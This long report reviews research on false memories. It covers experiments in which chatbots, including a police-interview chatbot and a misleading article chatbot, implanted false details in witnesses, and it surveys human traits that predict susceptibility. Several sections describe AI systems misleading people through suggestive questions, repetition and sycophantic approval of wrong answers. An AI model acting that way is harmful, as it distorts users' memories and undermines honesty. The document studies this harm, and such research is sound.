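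People may form a closer rapport with a human. Hsu's participants spoke most, and recalled the most correct details, when a human conducted both interviews. Most participants who had met both interviewers said they would rather discuss personal matters with a human professional. But the other interviewer was a stiff cartoon, and people who talk to a chatbot daily might answer differently. It is not known whether a warmer chatbot would cause more false memories.

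If a generative chatbot is more suggestive than a human interviewer, the most plausible reason is that it gives feedback more often. Approval from human interviewers increases false memories, and the police chatbot's comments appeared to do the same. Investigators can learn to keep a neutral face, but a generative chatbot normally replies to every message. Nothing suggests that approval from a machine has a stronger effect than the same approval from a person.

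In the implantation experiments, false memories were more common when suggestions included personal details, which relatives had supplied. A chatbot can pick up similar details from a long conversation or from its record of earlier ones, but whether this helps it implant memories is untested. A chatbot can also discuss the events of one evening for hours, which gives a suggestion more time to work but also gives a careful user more time to question it. The effect of these longer discussions is untested too.

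Consistent questioning can help or harm. A police officer quoted by Mississippi State University points out that even a well-meaning investigator can let biases slip into the questions, and Buchanan's human interviewer did depart from the protocol. A machine that always asks the same neutral questions avoids this, but a flawed one may repeat its flaw with every witness, and the matching errors could look like corroboration. Generative chatbots also vary their wording between conversations, so they are not as reliable as a script.

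A chatbot can be less suggestive than a human interviewer in each conversation and still do more harm in total, because it can reach far more people. Pataranutaporn and colleagues point out that older methods of implanting memories needed a person to build trust with each participant and guide them, which limited how many people they could affect. Suppose a careless detective adds one false detail to the memories of 20 percent of 100 witnesses, and a chatbot does the same to 0.1 percent of a million users. The detective is 200 times as suggestive per conversation, but the chatbot distorts 1,000 memories and the detective distorts 20.

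### More turns or more doses

The strongest argument that chatbots pose a new problem is that they make suggestions over many turns. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found more false memories of an article after a misleading chat than after a misleading summary. Unlike a page of text, a chatbot can wait for the user to commit to an answer and then approve it, or get the user to reason from a false premise. It can also answer a doubt, as the police chatbot did when a witness was unsure about the tattoo. If these interactions affect memory, a falsehood spread over a conversation should distort it more than the same falsehood printed the same number of times.

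Alternatively, a conversation may produce more false memories only because it exposes people to the false detail more often. In Mitchell and Zaragoza's experiments, repetition increased false memories without a chatbot responding to people's answers. Loftus and colleagues note that repetition had a stronger effect when the false detail came in different modalities, which a chat in a single text window doesn't provide.

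Reading AI-written misinformation once can also be enough to impair memory. For *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (2026), Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, read an AI-written police report about it once. Errors in the report significantly impaired their memory of the incident, even though they didn't discuss it with anyone.

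Conversation may even protect people from misinformation in some cases. *Misinformation modality and its effects on memory* describes an experiment that presented false details in a narrative, a direct interview or an indirect interview. People in the direct interview accepted less misinformation than those in the indirect one. Perhaps people are more likely to notice a false detail when they have to reply.

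For now, the simpler explanation is that chatbots expose people to the false details more times. The chatbots that misled people most also repeated or elaborated on those details, while the pre-scripted police chatbot, which only took turns, did not reliably distort memory more than a form did. Unlike a fixed text, a chatbot can respond when someone says they don't remember a tattoo, and this ability to answer objections is the most plausible source of any further effect. It is unknown how often such replies change anyone's mind.

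### The experiment that would decide it

An experiment could settle both questions by having a person and a language model interview people from the same script. Participants would watch a film and discuss it a day later in a chat window, after researchers truthfully told them whether their interviewer was a human or an AI. Both interviewers would choose their replies from the same approved list, so neither could improvise encouragement.

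The researchers would then vary how participants encountered the false details. Some would see each detail once, others four times in a single message, and others once in each of four turns. Comparing one mention with four in the same message would measure the effect of repetition, and comparing four mentions in one message with four spread across turns would measure what turn-taking adds. Within each version, half the participants would be told that their answers were correct and half would get a plain acknowledgement. The approval must not repeat the false detail, because that would add another mention. A group with no interview would provide the baseline.

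Half of each group would take the memory test the next day and the other half only after a week, so that an early test could not plant false details in the people tested later. Participants would describe the film freely before answering any direct questions, then say where each detail came from and whether they could picture it. Their answers would help distinguish false memories from changed beliefs and from deference to the interviewer.

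Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose the aim is to detect a difference of 0.25 false memories out of five between the human and the model, about half of what the police chatbot's comments seemed to add. With the spread of scores from the robbery experiment, an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual threshold requires:

people per interviewer = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.24 / 0.25)² ≈ 386

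Testing whether approval has a stronger effect when it comes from a model than from a person is harder, because it means comparing two differences. Detecting an effect of the same size would take about 3,100 people in total, and the robbery experiment had 200.

A fixed script can't show how often each interviewer would make a misleading suggestion unprompted. That needs a second stage, in which trained investigators and ordinary chatbots question witnesses in their own words. Independent coders, who don't know which interviews were done by a chatbot, then count the false details and the approving replies. A chatbot could mislead more witnesses than a detective by making more misleading suggestions, even if each suggestion is no more persuasive.

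## Which traits predict false memories in general

The same suggestion affects people very differently. In an experiment in Beijing, students read false details about two thefts they had just seen in pictures. Some accepted none of the details, while at least one accepted 88 percent. If stable traits explained such differences, an investigator could identify in advance the witnesses who needed the most careful questioning. Psychologists have looked for these traits since the 1970s and have found several weak predictors but no strong one.

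### Intelligence, perception and working memory

In *Individual differences in false memory from misinformation*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2010) showed 436 students in Beijing two stories of 50 slides each. Half an hour later, the students read what they thought was an eyewitness's account of each story, in which 12 of the 50 sentences were false. For example, a thief who hid behind a door in the slides hid behind a tree in the account. Ten minutes later, the students had to choose between the true detail, the false one and a new one, such as behind a car. They chose the false detail 32 percent of the time and the new one 8 percent.

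The students also took a long series of cognitive tests. The table shows the correlation (r) between each ability and false memories, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no link. A negative value means that students who did better on the test tended to have fewer false memories.

| Ability | r with choosing the false detail | r with also believing it was in the slides |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning | −0.35 | −0.23 |
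| Non-verbal IQ | −0.29 | −0.18 |
| Verbal IQ | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Visual perception | −0.29 | −0.14 |
| Noticing changes in a picture | −0.23 | −0.06 |
| Identifying musical tones | −0.23 | −0.20 |
| Recalling pictures | −0.18 | −0.05 |
| Working memory (holding and using information for a few seconds) | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Recognising faces | −0.16 | −0.15 |

The correlations are weaker in the right-hand column, which leaves out students who chose the false detail but said they had guessed or had only read it. So part of the apparent link between ability and false memory may come from gaps in the original memory, which would also explain why perception matters.

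The result for musical tones is odd, because the slides were silent and the students read the account on a screen. Zhu and colleagues think it shows that fine discrimination matters in hearing as well as in sight. The result could equally reflect some students being more alert or trying harder on every task.

These correlations may understate the role of intelligence in the wider population. The students attended one of China's top universities and had an average IQ of about 120, and a link is harder to detect among people with similar scores. But there is little evidence from other studies. In 1979, Loftus and two colleagues found no significant link between accepting misinformation and scores on a college entrance test. Brassil and colleagues reviewed the field in 2024 and found only nine studies that met their criteria, with a total of 23 results.

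### What a correlation means for one person

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people (the variance) that a trait accounts for. The figure for working memory is typical of this research:

share of variance explained = r² = (−0.17)² ≈ 0.03

Working memory accounts for about 3 percent of the differences in how many false details the students chose. Abstract reasoning, the best single predictor, accounts for about 12 percent, and the best four predictors together account for 15 percent.

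This helps very little in predicting how an individual will do. The students' rates of choosing false details had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. A student whose working memory is one standard deviation above average, which is better than about 84 percent of the others, would be expected to have a rate 0.17 × 18 ≈ 3 points below average, or about 7.0 of the 24 false details instead of 7.7. But the number chosen by students with that same working memory would still typically differ from the prediction by about four details in either direction.

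### Age

Older adults have more false memories than younger adults. *A meta-analysis of false memory in healthy and pathological cognitive aging* (Huan, Otgaar and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 150 articles. For false memories caused by suggestion, the gap was 0.46 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.26 to 0.67). If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen older adult would have more of them than a randomly chosen younger adult about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. Part of this gap may come from older adults' higher baseline.

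The gap was similar, at 0.54 standard deviations, for false memories that arise without suggestion. Researchers mostly study these with the Deese–Roediger–McDermott (DRM) procedure, in which people study a list of words such as "bed, rest, awake", and many later remember the word "sleep", which was not on it. Huan and colleagues think that older adults forget the exact details of an event faster than its gist, and are also worse at checking where a memory came from. People with Alzheimer's disease or milder cognitive impairment made more errors on the word-list task than healthy people of their age. The estimated gap was even larger for suggested false memories, but so uncertain that there may be no difference.

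Bernstein, Scoboria and colleagues (2017), in *"False Memory" is a linguistic convenience*, note that younger children tend to accept more misinformation than adults but make fewer word-list errors. Fuzzy-trace theory can explain both. To falsely remember "sleep" from a list of related words, a person has to notice what the words have in common, which adults do more readily. Resisting a false detail about an event depends more on remembering exactly what happened.

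### Dissociation, imagination and personality

Several of the traits researchers have studied most involve a weak sense of the difference between thought and reality. Dissociation is a failure to connect one's thoughts, feelings and experiences, as when a person looks in a mirror and doesn't recognise themselves. Absorption is a tendency to become engrossed in something, and fantasy proneness is a tendency to daydream intensely. One might also expect people with vivid mental imagery to mistake what they imagined for what they saw.

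Some early experiments supported these ideas. Ira Hyman and James Billings found in 1998 that students prone to dissociation and fantasy were more likely to accept an invented childhood event. Other researchers found that people with vivid imagery accepted more misinformation. But Nichols and Loftus (2019), in *Who is susceptible in three false memory tasks?*, point out that some of this evidence depended on lenient analysis. In one study, researchers compared people who accepted all three false details with everyone else. Splitting a group this way can produce a difference even when the full range of scores shows no link.

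Nichols and Loftus measured these traits in California students and gave them three tasks. In the misinformation task, the students watched a film of an electrician stealing things and read an account with four false details, such as a can of Pepsi instead of Coke. The second task used word lists. In the third, the students heard short instructions, such as "push the toy car", and carried out some of them. A week later they imagined doing various actions, and a week after that they said which ones they had really done. They claimed to have done 3 percent of the actions they had neither heard nor imagined, and 16 percent of those they had not heard but had imagined five times.

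Between 244 and 297 students completed each task. The correlations with false memories were:

| Trait | Misinformation | Word lists | Imagined actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissociation | 0.01 | −0.06 | 0.20 |
| Absorption | −0.01 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Fantasy proneness | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Vividness of imagery | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Extraversion | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Agreeableness | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.14 |
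| Conscientiousness | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Neuroticism (proneness to worry) | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Openness | 0.05 | −0.06 | 0.04 |
| Solving puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | −0.07 | −0.20 | 0.00 |

Only four of these 30 correlations are statistically significant (0.20, 0.15, −0.14 and −0.20), and we would expect one or two to be significant by chance. None of the four is in the misinformation column. However, the misinformation task used just four false details per person, so it measures susceptibility only roughly and could easily miss a weak link. Zhu and colleagues used 24, which may be one reason they found more links.

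Bernstein and colleagues regard dissociation as perhaps the most consistent predictor of false memories in the field, and they found weak positive links between dissociation and errors in all three of their tasks. A likely reason is that people who lose track of their thoughts find it harder to tell later whether they saw something or only imagined it.

The findings on personality are harder to reconcile. In one implantation experiment, false memories were more common when an introverted participant had an extraverted interviewer. In another, which used guided visualisation, extraverts were more susceptible. Susceptibility may depend on how the two people get on rather than on the personality of either.

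A second paper from the Beijing project, on personality, found that students low in novelty seeking (those less drawn to new experiences) had more false memories, as reported in *Proneness to false memory generation predicts pseudoscientific belief endorsement* (Martínez, Barberia and Rodríguez-Ferreiro, 2024). According to Nichols and Loftus, the most susceptible students combined low cognitive ability with traits such as high cooperativeness, high dependence on reward and little fear of other people's disapproval. The lack of fear is surprising if people accept false details in order to please. A profile with so many parts could also be partly due to chance, because there are many possible combinations to test.

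### The Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale

The best-known test of how people respond to suggestive questioning is the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, which the forensic psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson published in 1984. An examiner reads out a short story about a robbery. The person being tested then says everything they remember, usually once immediately and again about 50 minutes later, which shows how well they remember the story before any suggestion.

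The examiner then asks 20 questions, 15 of them misleading. The first score, Yield, is the number of misleading questions the person goes along with, from 0 to 15. Next, the examiner firmly tells the person, however well they did, that they made a number of errors and must answer all the questions again, more accurately. The second score, Shift, is the number of answers that clearly change, from 0 to 20.

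The two scores can be added to give a total, but people with the same total can be vulnerable in different ways. Suppose one witness goes along with ten misleading questions and changes one answer under criticism, while another goes along with two and changes nine. Both have a total of 11, but the first is at risk from an interviewer who slips a false detail into a question, and the second from one who expresses disapproval. A changed answer isn't always a mistake, since the person may be correcting an earlier error.

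A chatbot that asks misleading questions would engage the tendency that Yield measures. Its feedback would engage the tendency that Shift measures only if it disputed the user's answer, as the police chatbot did when a witness doubted that any robber had a tattoo. The scale includes no praise, so neither score measures how a person would react to a chatbot that called a wrong answer correct. A sycophantic chatbot rarely tells users they are mistaken, so it would put little pressure on people with high Shift scores. People who readily accept a false premise might be most at risk from it, because its approval could then strengthen the error, but this is a prediction from how the scale works and not a finding.

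It is also unclear how much the scale measures memory. In *Revisiting the domain of suggestion*, Stein, Faerman and colleagues (2025) describe tests of this type as mainly measuring compliance and note that people with lower intelligence tend to score as more suggestible. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, scores on a compliance questionnaire had little or no correlation with false memories.

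Suggestibility is also more than one trait. Stein and colleagues combined correlations from 18 studies and found that scores on two tests of suggestive questioning correlated strongly with each other (r = 0.86). But these scores barely correlated (r = 0.07) with how people respond to open suggestions like those a hypnotist gives, such as that their arm is too stiff to bend. People with dissociative disorders respond unusually strongly to open suggestions but normally to misleading questions, and people with psychosis show the reverse.

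### Sleep, stress and distrust of one's own memory

Some risks come from a person's state at the time. A normally calm witness, for example, may be terrified during a robbery. Leo and colleagues write that extreme stress narrows attention while a memory is forming, and that anxiety and depression increase errors during retrieval. They also list a history of trauma as a risk. A general tendency to worry seems to matter much less, since the correlations for neuroticism in Nichols and Loftus's experiment were all below 0.1.

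Leo and colleagues also count lost sleep as a risk, but ordinary sleep has a less consistent effect. In word-list experiments, false memories have sometimes increased and sometimes decreased after a night's sleep. *Sample records for false memory effects*, a collection of abstracts on the US website Science.gov, includes a 2017 experiment that used the Gudjonsson scale. Over the 12 hours after hearing the story, people who stayed awake forgot some of it, while those who slept that night did not. The two groups had similar numbers of false memories. Neither group was short of sleep, so this result doesn't conflict with the evidence on sleep loss.

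People who distrust their own memory may rely more on whoever is questioning them, but they may also be more careful about what they claim to remember. Gudjonsson and a colleague described suspects in the 1980s who came to doubt their memories under interrogation and accepted what the police told them. The criticism in the Gudjonsson scale could create a mild version of this doubt. However, Nichols and Loftus describe an experiment in which people who reported more everyday mental slips made fewer word-list errors, perhaps because people who expect to be wrong hesitate before claiming to remember a word. That caution helps when there is nobody to defer to, but in an interview the same people might defer to the interviewer. Which effect is stronger may depend on the situation, so distrust is hard to treat as a simple risk factor.

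### Attitudes that fit the false detail

People also seem to form false memories more easily when the content fits their opinions. Martínez and colleagues cite experiments with invented news stories about COVID-19 vaccines, in which people falsely remembered more of the stories that matched their views. Other experiments found the same for political views. But belief in pseudoscience did not predict false memories of invented stories about cancer, so the effect is not universal.

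This susceptibility depends on how well a claim fits a person's views, rather than on a general weakness. A supporter and an opponent of vaccination could be equally susceptible overall, but to different stories. The responses may also include many changed beliefs rather than false memories, since someone who finds a story believable may reasonably assume that they came across it at the time.

*Fake memories* (2024), a meta-analysis, found that people who reasoned more analytically and were very interested in the topic were the least likely to report false memories of invented news. Neither general cognitive ability nor knowledge of the subject made a detectable difference. In the Beijing study, by contrast, cognitive ability was the best predictor. The tasks differ because people can reject an invented news story as implausible, but plausibility doesn't help them remember whether a thief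 hid behind a tree or a door.

### Weak links between tasks

These predictors are less useful than they could be because people who make many errors in one false-memory task often make few in another. In *False Memory ≠ False Memory*, Ost, Blank and colleagues (2013) showed 120 students security footage of a jewellery-shop robbery, then gave them false details through a written statement or an actor posing as another witness. The students also studied word lists, and later falsely recognised 68 percent of the theme words missing from the lists, such as "sleep", compared with 3 percent of unrelated new words. Both procedures worked well, but the 30 correlations between errors in one and errors in the other averaged −0.01.

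Patihis, Frenda and Loftus (2018), in *False Memory Tasks Do Not Reliably Predict Other False Memories*, gave 163 adults a misinformation task, word lists and false news stories, and found no consistent links among them. Bernstein and colleagues tested 360 students with the same kind of slides as the Beijing experiment, word lists, and a false suggestion that they had once been ill from eating spoiled peach yogurt. These are the correlations between accepting misinformation and falsely recognising theme words:

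| Source | People | r |
|---|---|---|
| Ost and colleagues | 120 | −0.03 |
| Patihis and colleagues | 163 | 0.01 |
| Five studies pooled by Bernstein and colleagues, including the two above | 943 | 0.05 |
| Bernstein and colleagues' own experiment | 353 | 0.13 |
| Nichols and Loftus | up to 283 | 0.14 |

Students who came to believe more strongly in the yogurt incident also accepted slightly more false details about the thefts (r = 0.15). This correlation between a changed belief about childhood and errors about details of a witnessed event is at least as strong as most of the correlations between the laboratory tasks.

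Poor measurement can hide a real link, because random error in either score pulls the correlation toward zero. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the two tests' reliabilities, which measure how consistent each test is. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, these were 0.64 for misinformation and 0.85 for theme words:

corrected r = 0.13 / √(0.64 × 0.85) ≈ 0.18

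Even with perfect tests, then, one kind of error would explain only about 3 percent of the differences in the other.

The same holds outside student samples. In *Age-related changes in susceptibility to false memories in different tasks*, Devitt and Foster (2025) found no significant correlations among three false-memory tasks in older adults. *Weak correlations among 13 episodic memory tasks* compared 13 kinds of memory for the same public event, including answers to leading questions and false memories of invented news. People's results on any one task were fairly stable over time but predicted very little about their results on the others, even though every task concerned the same event.

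### One general trait or several separate weaknesses

Despite these results, some people may be more prone to false memories in general. Most of the tasks require source monitoring, so a person who is bad at it should make errors in all of those. The correlations in the two most recent student experiments are small but positive. In some studies, people who reported alien abductions or past lives also made more word-list errors than others. Martínez and colleagues found that people who accepted more false details about two thefts were more likely to believe in pseudoscience, such as flower remedies, although the thefts had nothing to do with health.

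None of this evidence is strong. People who report past lives are an extreme group, so findings about them may not apply to most witnesses. The link between belief in pseudoscience and false memories could come from a third factor, such as analytical thinking, since believers tend to do worse on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer.

The case for separate weaknesses depends on people being consistent within a single task. In one experiment that Nichols and Loftus cite, word-list errors correlated at 0.76 with errors on the same kind of test two weeks later. Among the students in Beijing, false memories of one story correlated at 0.58 with false memories of the other. If false-memory scores were mostly luck, these correlations would be much lower. People seem to differ in lasting ways, but mainly in how they handle a particular kind of material. The opposite results for children also fit this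 view.

The psychologist Lawrence Patihis has suggested why traits predict misinformation errors so poorly. People who take in information well form strong memories of both the event and the false account that follows, while people who take in little form weak memories of both. Because the two memories are about equally strong in either case, both groups may end up with a similar number of false memories. This can't be the whole explanation, because it predicts no link with ability and the Beijing students showed one. But it could explain why the link was modest.

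The most plausible view is that some people are slightly more prone to false memories in general, but that much larger differences between people are specific to each task. Nearly everyone is susceptible to some degree. Only eight of the 297 people in Nichols and Loftus's misinformation task avoided every false detail, although this figure exaggerates how common susceptibility is, because each question had only two possible answers and people who had forgotten the film had to guess.

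Nichols and Loftus describe a 2014 court case in which an expert witness argued that an alleged abuse victim was unlikely to have false memories because she had scored low on the Gudjonsson scale, which measures suggestibility under questioning. They reply that no published evidence showed that the scale predicted other types of false memory. They worry more that a therapist might take a low score as permission to use suggestive techniques on a client who seems resistant to them. Six years after Nichols and Loftus, Stein and colleagues cite newer work and call suggestibility under questioning a reliable predictor of false memories and false confessions. Even if that is true of groups, a low score can't establish that one person's memory is accurate.

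## Which traits predicted false memories in the AI experiments

The AI experiments mostly measured different traits from the ones memory researchers had tested for decades. In the robbery experiment, Chan and colleagues asked people how much experience they had with AI, whether they trusted it and how interested they were in crime, but did not measure intelligence, dissociation or suggestibility under questioning. Experience with chatbots and experience with AI in general both predicted false memories, but in opposite directions. The other AI experiments give little support to either result.

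### The regression in the robbery experiment

Participants answered most of these questions after the memory test on the first day. Chan and colleagues then ran a regression, which estimates how each measure relates to the number of false memories among people who are alike on the other measures. It produced 17 coefficients. A positive coefficient means that people who scored higher on that measure tended to have more false memories.

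The table shows the nine factors most relevant to this report. The others include mood after the video, mental workload and personal experience of crime, none of which was significant. The 95 percent intervals are calculated here from the published standard errors.

| Measure | Coefficient | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience with chatbots | −0.649 | −1.00 to −0.29 | 0.0003 |
| Experience with AI in general | 0.559 | 0.23 to 0.89 | 0.001 |
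| Interest in crime and investigations | 0.225 | 0.05 to 0.40 | 0.012 |
| Positive attitude to AI | 0.281 | −0.09 to 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Being male rather than female | −0.422 | −1.05 to 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Need for cognition (enjoying hard thinking) | −0.138 | −0.36 to 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Age, per year | −0.013 | −0.04 to 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Education | 0.111 | −0.10 to 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Trust in the AI | 0.151 | −0.20 to 0.50 | 0.40 |

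With 17 coefficients, we would expect about one to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. The strict Bonferroni correction divides that threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 / 17 ≈ 0.003

Both kinds of experience pass the strict threshold. Interest in crime fails it, and also fails the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which would require the third-smallest p-value to be below 0.0088. The paper prints the p-value for chatbot experience as 0.00341 in the text and 0.000341 in the table. The first would just miss the strict threshold, but the second must be correct because it matches the published z value of −3.58.

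The researchers preregistered a hypothesis that factors "such as age, gender, and education level" would change the chatbots' effect, but none of these three predicted false memories. The paper still describes the hypothesis as supported, based on the results for experience and interest in crime. Those results are better treated as hypotheses for another experiment to test.

The null results also don't rule out links to false memories. The interval for trust reaches 0.50, almost as high as the estimate for experience with AI, so trust could matter a good deal. The interval for gender is even wider.

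### How large the differences would be

What a coefficient means in practice depends on the type of model, which the paper does not name. Chan and colleagues used a statistics package called lme4. It reports z values, as their table does, for models with a log or logit link, and t values for ordinary linear models. A log link works with the logarithm of the expected number of false memories. A logit link works with the logarithm of the odds of accepting a false detail. With either one, raising e to the power of the coefficient gives a ratio for each step up the answer scale:

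experience with chatbots: e^(−0.649) ≈ 0.52

experience with AI in general: e^(0.559) ≈ 1.75

If the model used a log link, a person one step higher in chatbot experience would be expected to have about half as many false memories as an otherwise similar person. With a logit link, the odds would fall by about half instead. The difference between the two is easier to see in numbers of false memories. Starting from the generative chatbot group's average of 1.82 out of five, one step would change the expected number to:

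| Type of model | One step more experience with chatbots | One step more experience with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Log link | 0.95 | 3.18 |
| Logit link | 1.15 | 2.50 |

These differences are large compared with the effect of the generative chatbot's comments. The comments attracted more attention than any other part of the experiment, but they seemed to add only about half a false memory per person.

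### Why the two kinds of experience point in opposite directions

General experience with AI went with more false memories and experience with chatbots went with fewer, even though people who know a lot about AI have usually used chatbots too. A regression can produce this pattern because each coefficient compares people who are alike on the other measure. Between two people who have each tried a chatbot a few times, the regression predicts more false memories for the one who also works with image-recognition software. Between two people with the same general experience of AI, it predicts fewer for the one who uses a chatbot far more often.

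For a person who is one step higher on both measures, the two coefficients nearly cancel out:

e^(−0.649 + 0.559) ≈ 0.91

That is a reduction of about 9 percent, which is probably well within the margin of error. Being more experienced with this technology overall made almost no difference. The regression's prediction depends on the gap between the two kinds of experience, and for someone one step higher on AI and one step lower on chatbots, it is dramatic:

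e^(0.559 + 0.649) ≈ 3.3

With a log link, such a person would be expected to have 3.3 times as many false memories. That is about the ratio between people who talked to the generative chatbot and people who had no interview. It is hard to believe that such a modest difference in background matters as much as the whole interview. If the two measures overlap heavily, few people score much higher on one than the other, and a handful of unusual participants could create much of the pattern. The paper doesn't report how each kind of experience relates to false memories on its own, which would be a simple check.

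Chan and colleagues suggest that people who are new to chatbots are less sceptical of them, and that people who know AI in general may not realise that chatbots make things up. Both explanations are about misplaced trust, so people who trusted the AI more should have had more false memories. The estimate for trust is in that direction, but it is small and unreliable. The regression also compares people with equal ratings of trust, so if trust were the whole explanation and the ratings measured it well, experience should have added little to the prediction.

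### Errors in general or vulnerability to a chatbot

The regression relates each trait to the number of false memories, and even people who had no interview averaged 0.54. A trait could therefore predict errors without having anything to do with the chatbot. The paper's abstract calls people with these traits "more susceptible", but the regression can't show that a chatbot affected them more than it affected others.

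In an invented example, people new to chatbots average 1.0 false memories with no interview and 2.3 after talking to the chatbot, while regular users average 0.3 and 1.6. The newcomers have more false memories in both cases, so lack of experience predicts false memories. But the chatbot adds 1.3 in each group, so it harms both equally.

To separate the two possibilities, a regression needs an interaction, a term that lets the effect of a trait differ between people who talked to the chatbot and people who did not:

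false memories = a + b × trait + c × chatbot + d × (trait × chatbot)

Here "chatbot" is 1 for people who talked to it and 0 for everyone else. The coefficient b measures how the trait relates to errors without a chatbot, and d measures how much that relationship changes with a chatbot. Only d can show whether people with the trait are especially vulnerable to chatbots, and the published table omits it. The researchers used a mixed-effects model, which can give each experimental group its own average. This would adjust for the generative chatbot group having more false memories overall, but the model would still estimate a single effect of each trait for all groups.

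Chan and colleagues propose that people interested in crime formed more false memories because they engaged more with the questions and so absorbed the false details more deeply. They also mention people's existing expectations about crime, which could produce errors without prompting from an interviewer. For example, someone who watches a lot of crime drama may assume that robbers have a getaway car and a bag for the money.

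It is also unclear whether the regression includes all 200 participants. Three of its measures are ratings of whether people trusted the AI, found it empathetic and would recommend it, but half of the participants had not talked to an AI in the experiment. The paper does not report whether they rated AI in general or were left out. If they were left out, the regression estimated 17 coefficients from the 100 people who had talked to a chatbot.

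### Traits in the later experiments

Pataranutaporn and colleagues ran a similar regression, with eight coefficients, for their experiment with edited images and AI-generated videos. Only age was significant (−0.031 per year, p = 0.010), and younger people made more errors. This result too would miss a strict threshold for eight tests (0.00625). If the coefficient is in numbers of false memories, a 20-year-old would have about 0.9 more than a 50-year-old. For comparison, the four groups averaged between 2.3 and 4.6 false memories out of 12.

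In earlier research, older adults had more false memories. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that young people are more used to AI-filtered pictures and therefore less suspicious of them. But neither familiarity with AI filters (p = 0.65) nor scepticism about official information and the media (p = 0.17) predicted errors in the same regression. The sample could also explain the result. Participants were 38 on average, probably few were over 65, and older people who take part in paid online studies may have better memories than others their age. Gender, education and self-rated memory made no reliable difference.

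The experiment in which people discussed an article with a misleading chatbot measured much the same traits. Hedrih lists familiarity with AI, self-rated memory and distrust of official information, but reports no results for them, and neither does the abstract by Pataranutaporn and colleagues. The blog post *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?* reports, without giving figures, that people with more education were slightly more susceptible, perhaps because they had longer and deeper discussions with the chatbot. This explanation would be easy to test by counting how many messages each person exchanged and how often the false points came up. In the robbery and image experiments, the estimates also show more susceptibility among people with more education, but both effects are small enough to be chance.

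The best evidence on trust comes from Sim and colleagues' experiment with summaries of a car accident. Neuroscience News reports that familiarity with AI and trust in it did not protect people from the false details. The report gives no statistics, so a small effect remains possible. If the analysis used only the question about the road sign, it would have been especially likely to miss an effect, because a single right-or-wrong answer is a poor measure of how susceptible a person is.

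In their small study of witness statements, Zhou and colleagues looked at how clearly people felt they understood the event, a robbery. Among those who used the ordinary version of GPT, people who felt clearer about the robbery were more likely to trust the model's output. Among those who used the version with an interview protocol, feeling clear was a better guide to how much people actually recalled.

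Only 13 people used the ordinary version, and in a group that small, a correlation must exceed about 0.55 to be significant. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because participants rated their clarity an hour after writing the statement. A fluent account from GPT may have made them feel clearer and trust it more. Trusting the output is also different from having a false memory. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that feeling sure of what one saw offers any protection.

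### Where the experiments agree

| Trait | Police chatbot | Edited images and video | Summaries of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience with chatbots | Fewer false memories | Not measured | Not reported separately |
| Experience with AI | More false memories | No reliable link (AI filters only) | No difference |
| Trust or scepticism | No reliable link | No reliable link | No difference |
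| Age | No reliable link | Slightly more in younger people | Not reported |
| Gender | No reliable link | No reliable link | Not reported |
| Education | No reliable link | No reliable link | Not reported |

The most consistent result is that how much people trusted AI made little difference. This fits the source-monitoring explanation, since distrust can't help people who have forgotten that a detail came from the AI. General knowledge of AI did not protect people in any of the three experiments, and in the robbery experiment, people who knew more about AI made more errors.

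Much the same team ran the first two experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be. The MIT Media Lab presents them, along with the article experiment, as "three interconnected studies". The accident experiment is independent, but it tested people who read a summary, so it can't confirm or refute the robbery experiment's finding about chatbot experience, which so far rests on one regression.

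### How many people a better test would need

Most of the traits in the older research had correlations with false memories of 0.2 or less. An experiment with an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual threshold needs about this many people:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(r))² + 3

The robbery experiment's 200 participants were just enough to detect a correlation of 0.2, which takes about 194 people, if the researchers had tested only one trait and included everyone. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 would have taken about 780. With 17 tests and a strict correction, they would have needed about 360 people for a correlation of 0.2 and 1,450 for 0.1. These estimates use the inverse hyperbolic tangent (arctanh) to put correlations on a scale where their margin of error depends only on the number of people.

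Only 50 people talked to the generative chatbot. A sample of that size can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.39 or stronger, and the link between false memories and abstract reasoning in the Beijing study was weaker than that. Sim and colleagues probably had about 165 people reading misleading summaries, enough to reliably detect a correlation of about 0.22.

Testing whether a trait predicts false memories more strongly in one group than in another requires even more people. If a trait had a correlation of 0.2 with false memories among people who talked to a chatbot and no correlation among people who had no interview, detecting that difference would take about 385 people in each group, or 770 in total.

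Small samples also exaggerate the effects they do find. In the robbery experiment's regression, the coefficient for experience with AI had a standard error of 0.17, so the estimate had to be at least 0.33 to be significant and about 0.51 to pass the strict correction. If the true value were 0.2, the experiment could only have detected it by overestimating it. The published estimate of 0.559 may well be too high for this reason, and so may the estimate for chatbot experience.

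### People the experiments did not set out to test

Chan and colleagues recruited adults online who were fluent in English, and excluded 39 people who failed attention checks. This is normal and improves the data, but people who pay little attention to a video may also be the most easily misled about it. The image experiment recruited US adults aged 20 to 73. Zhou and colleagues recruited 28 participants through a university network, and half of them used GPT every day, so we can learn little about beginners from that study.

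None of these experiments was designed to test children. The closest evidence, from studies of interview questions written by an LLM and of robots and avatars, is too mixed to show whether children would be more or less vulnerable than adults.

The experiments also did not focus on people with dementia or psychosis. The older research suggests that both groups may be at higher risk, though for dementia the evidence on suggested details is uncertain. It is not known whether a chatbot would affect them more strongly, or less strongly because it puts less social pressure on them.

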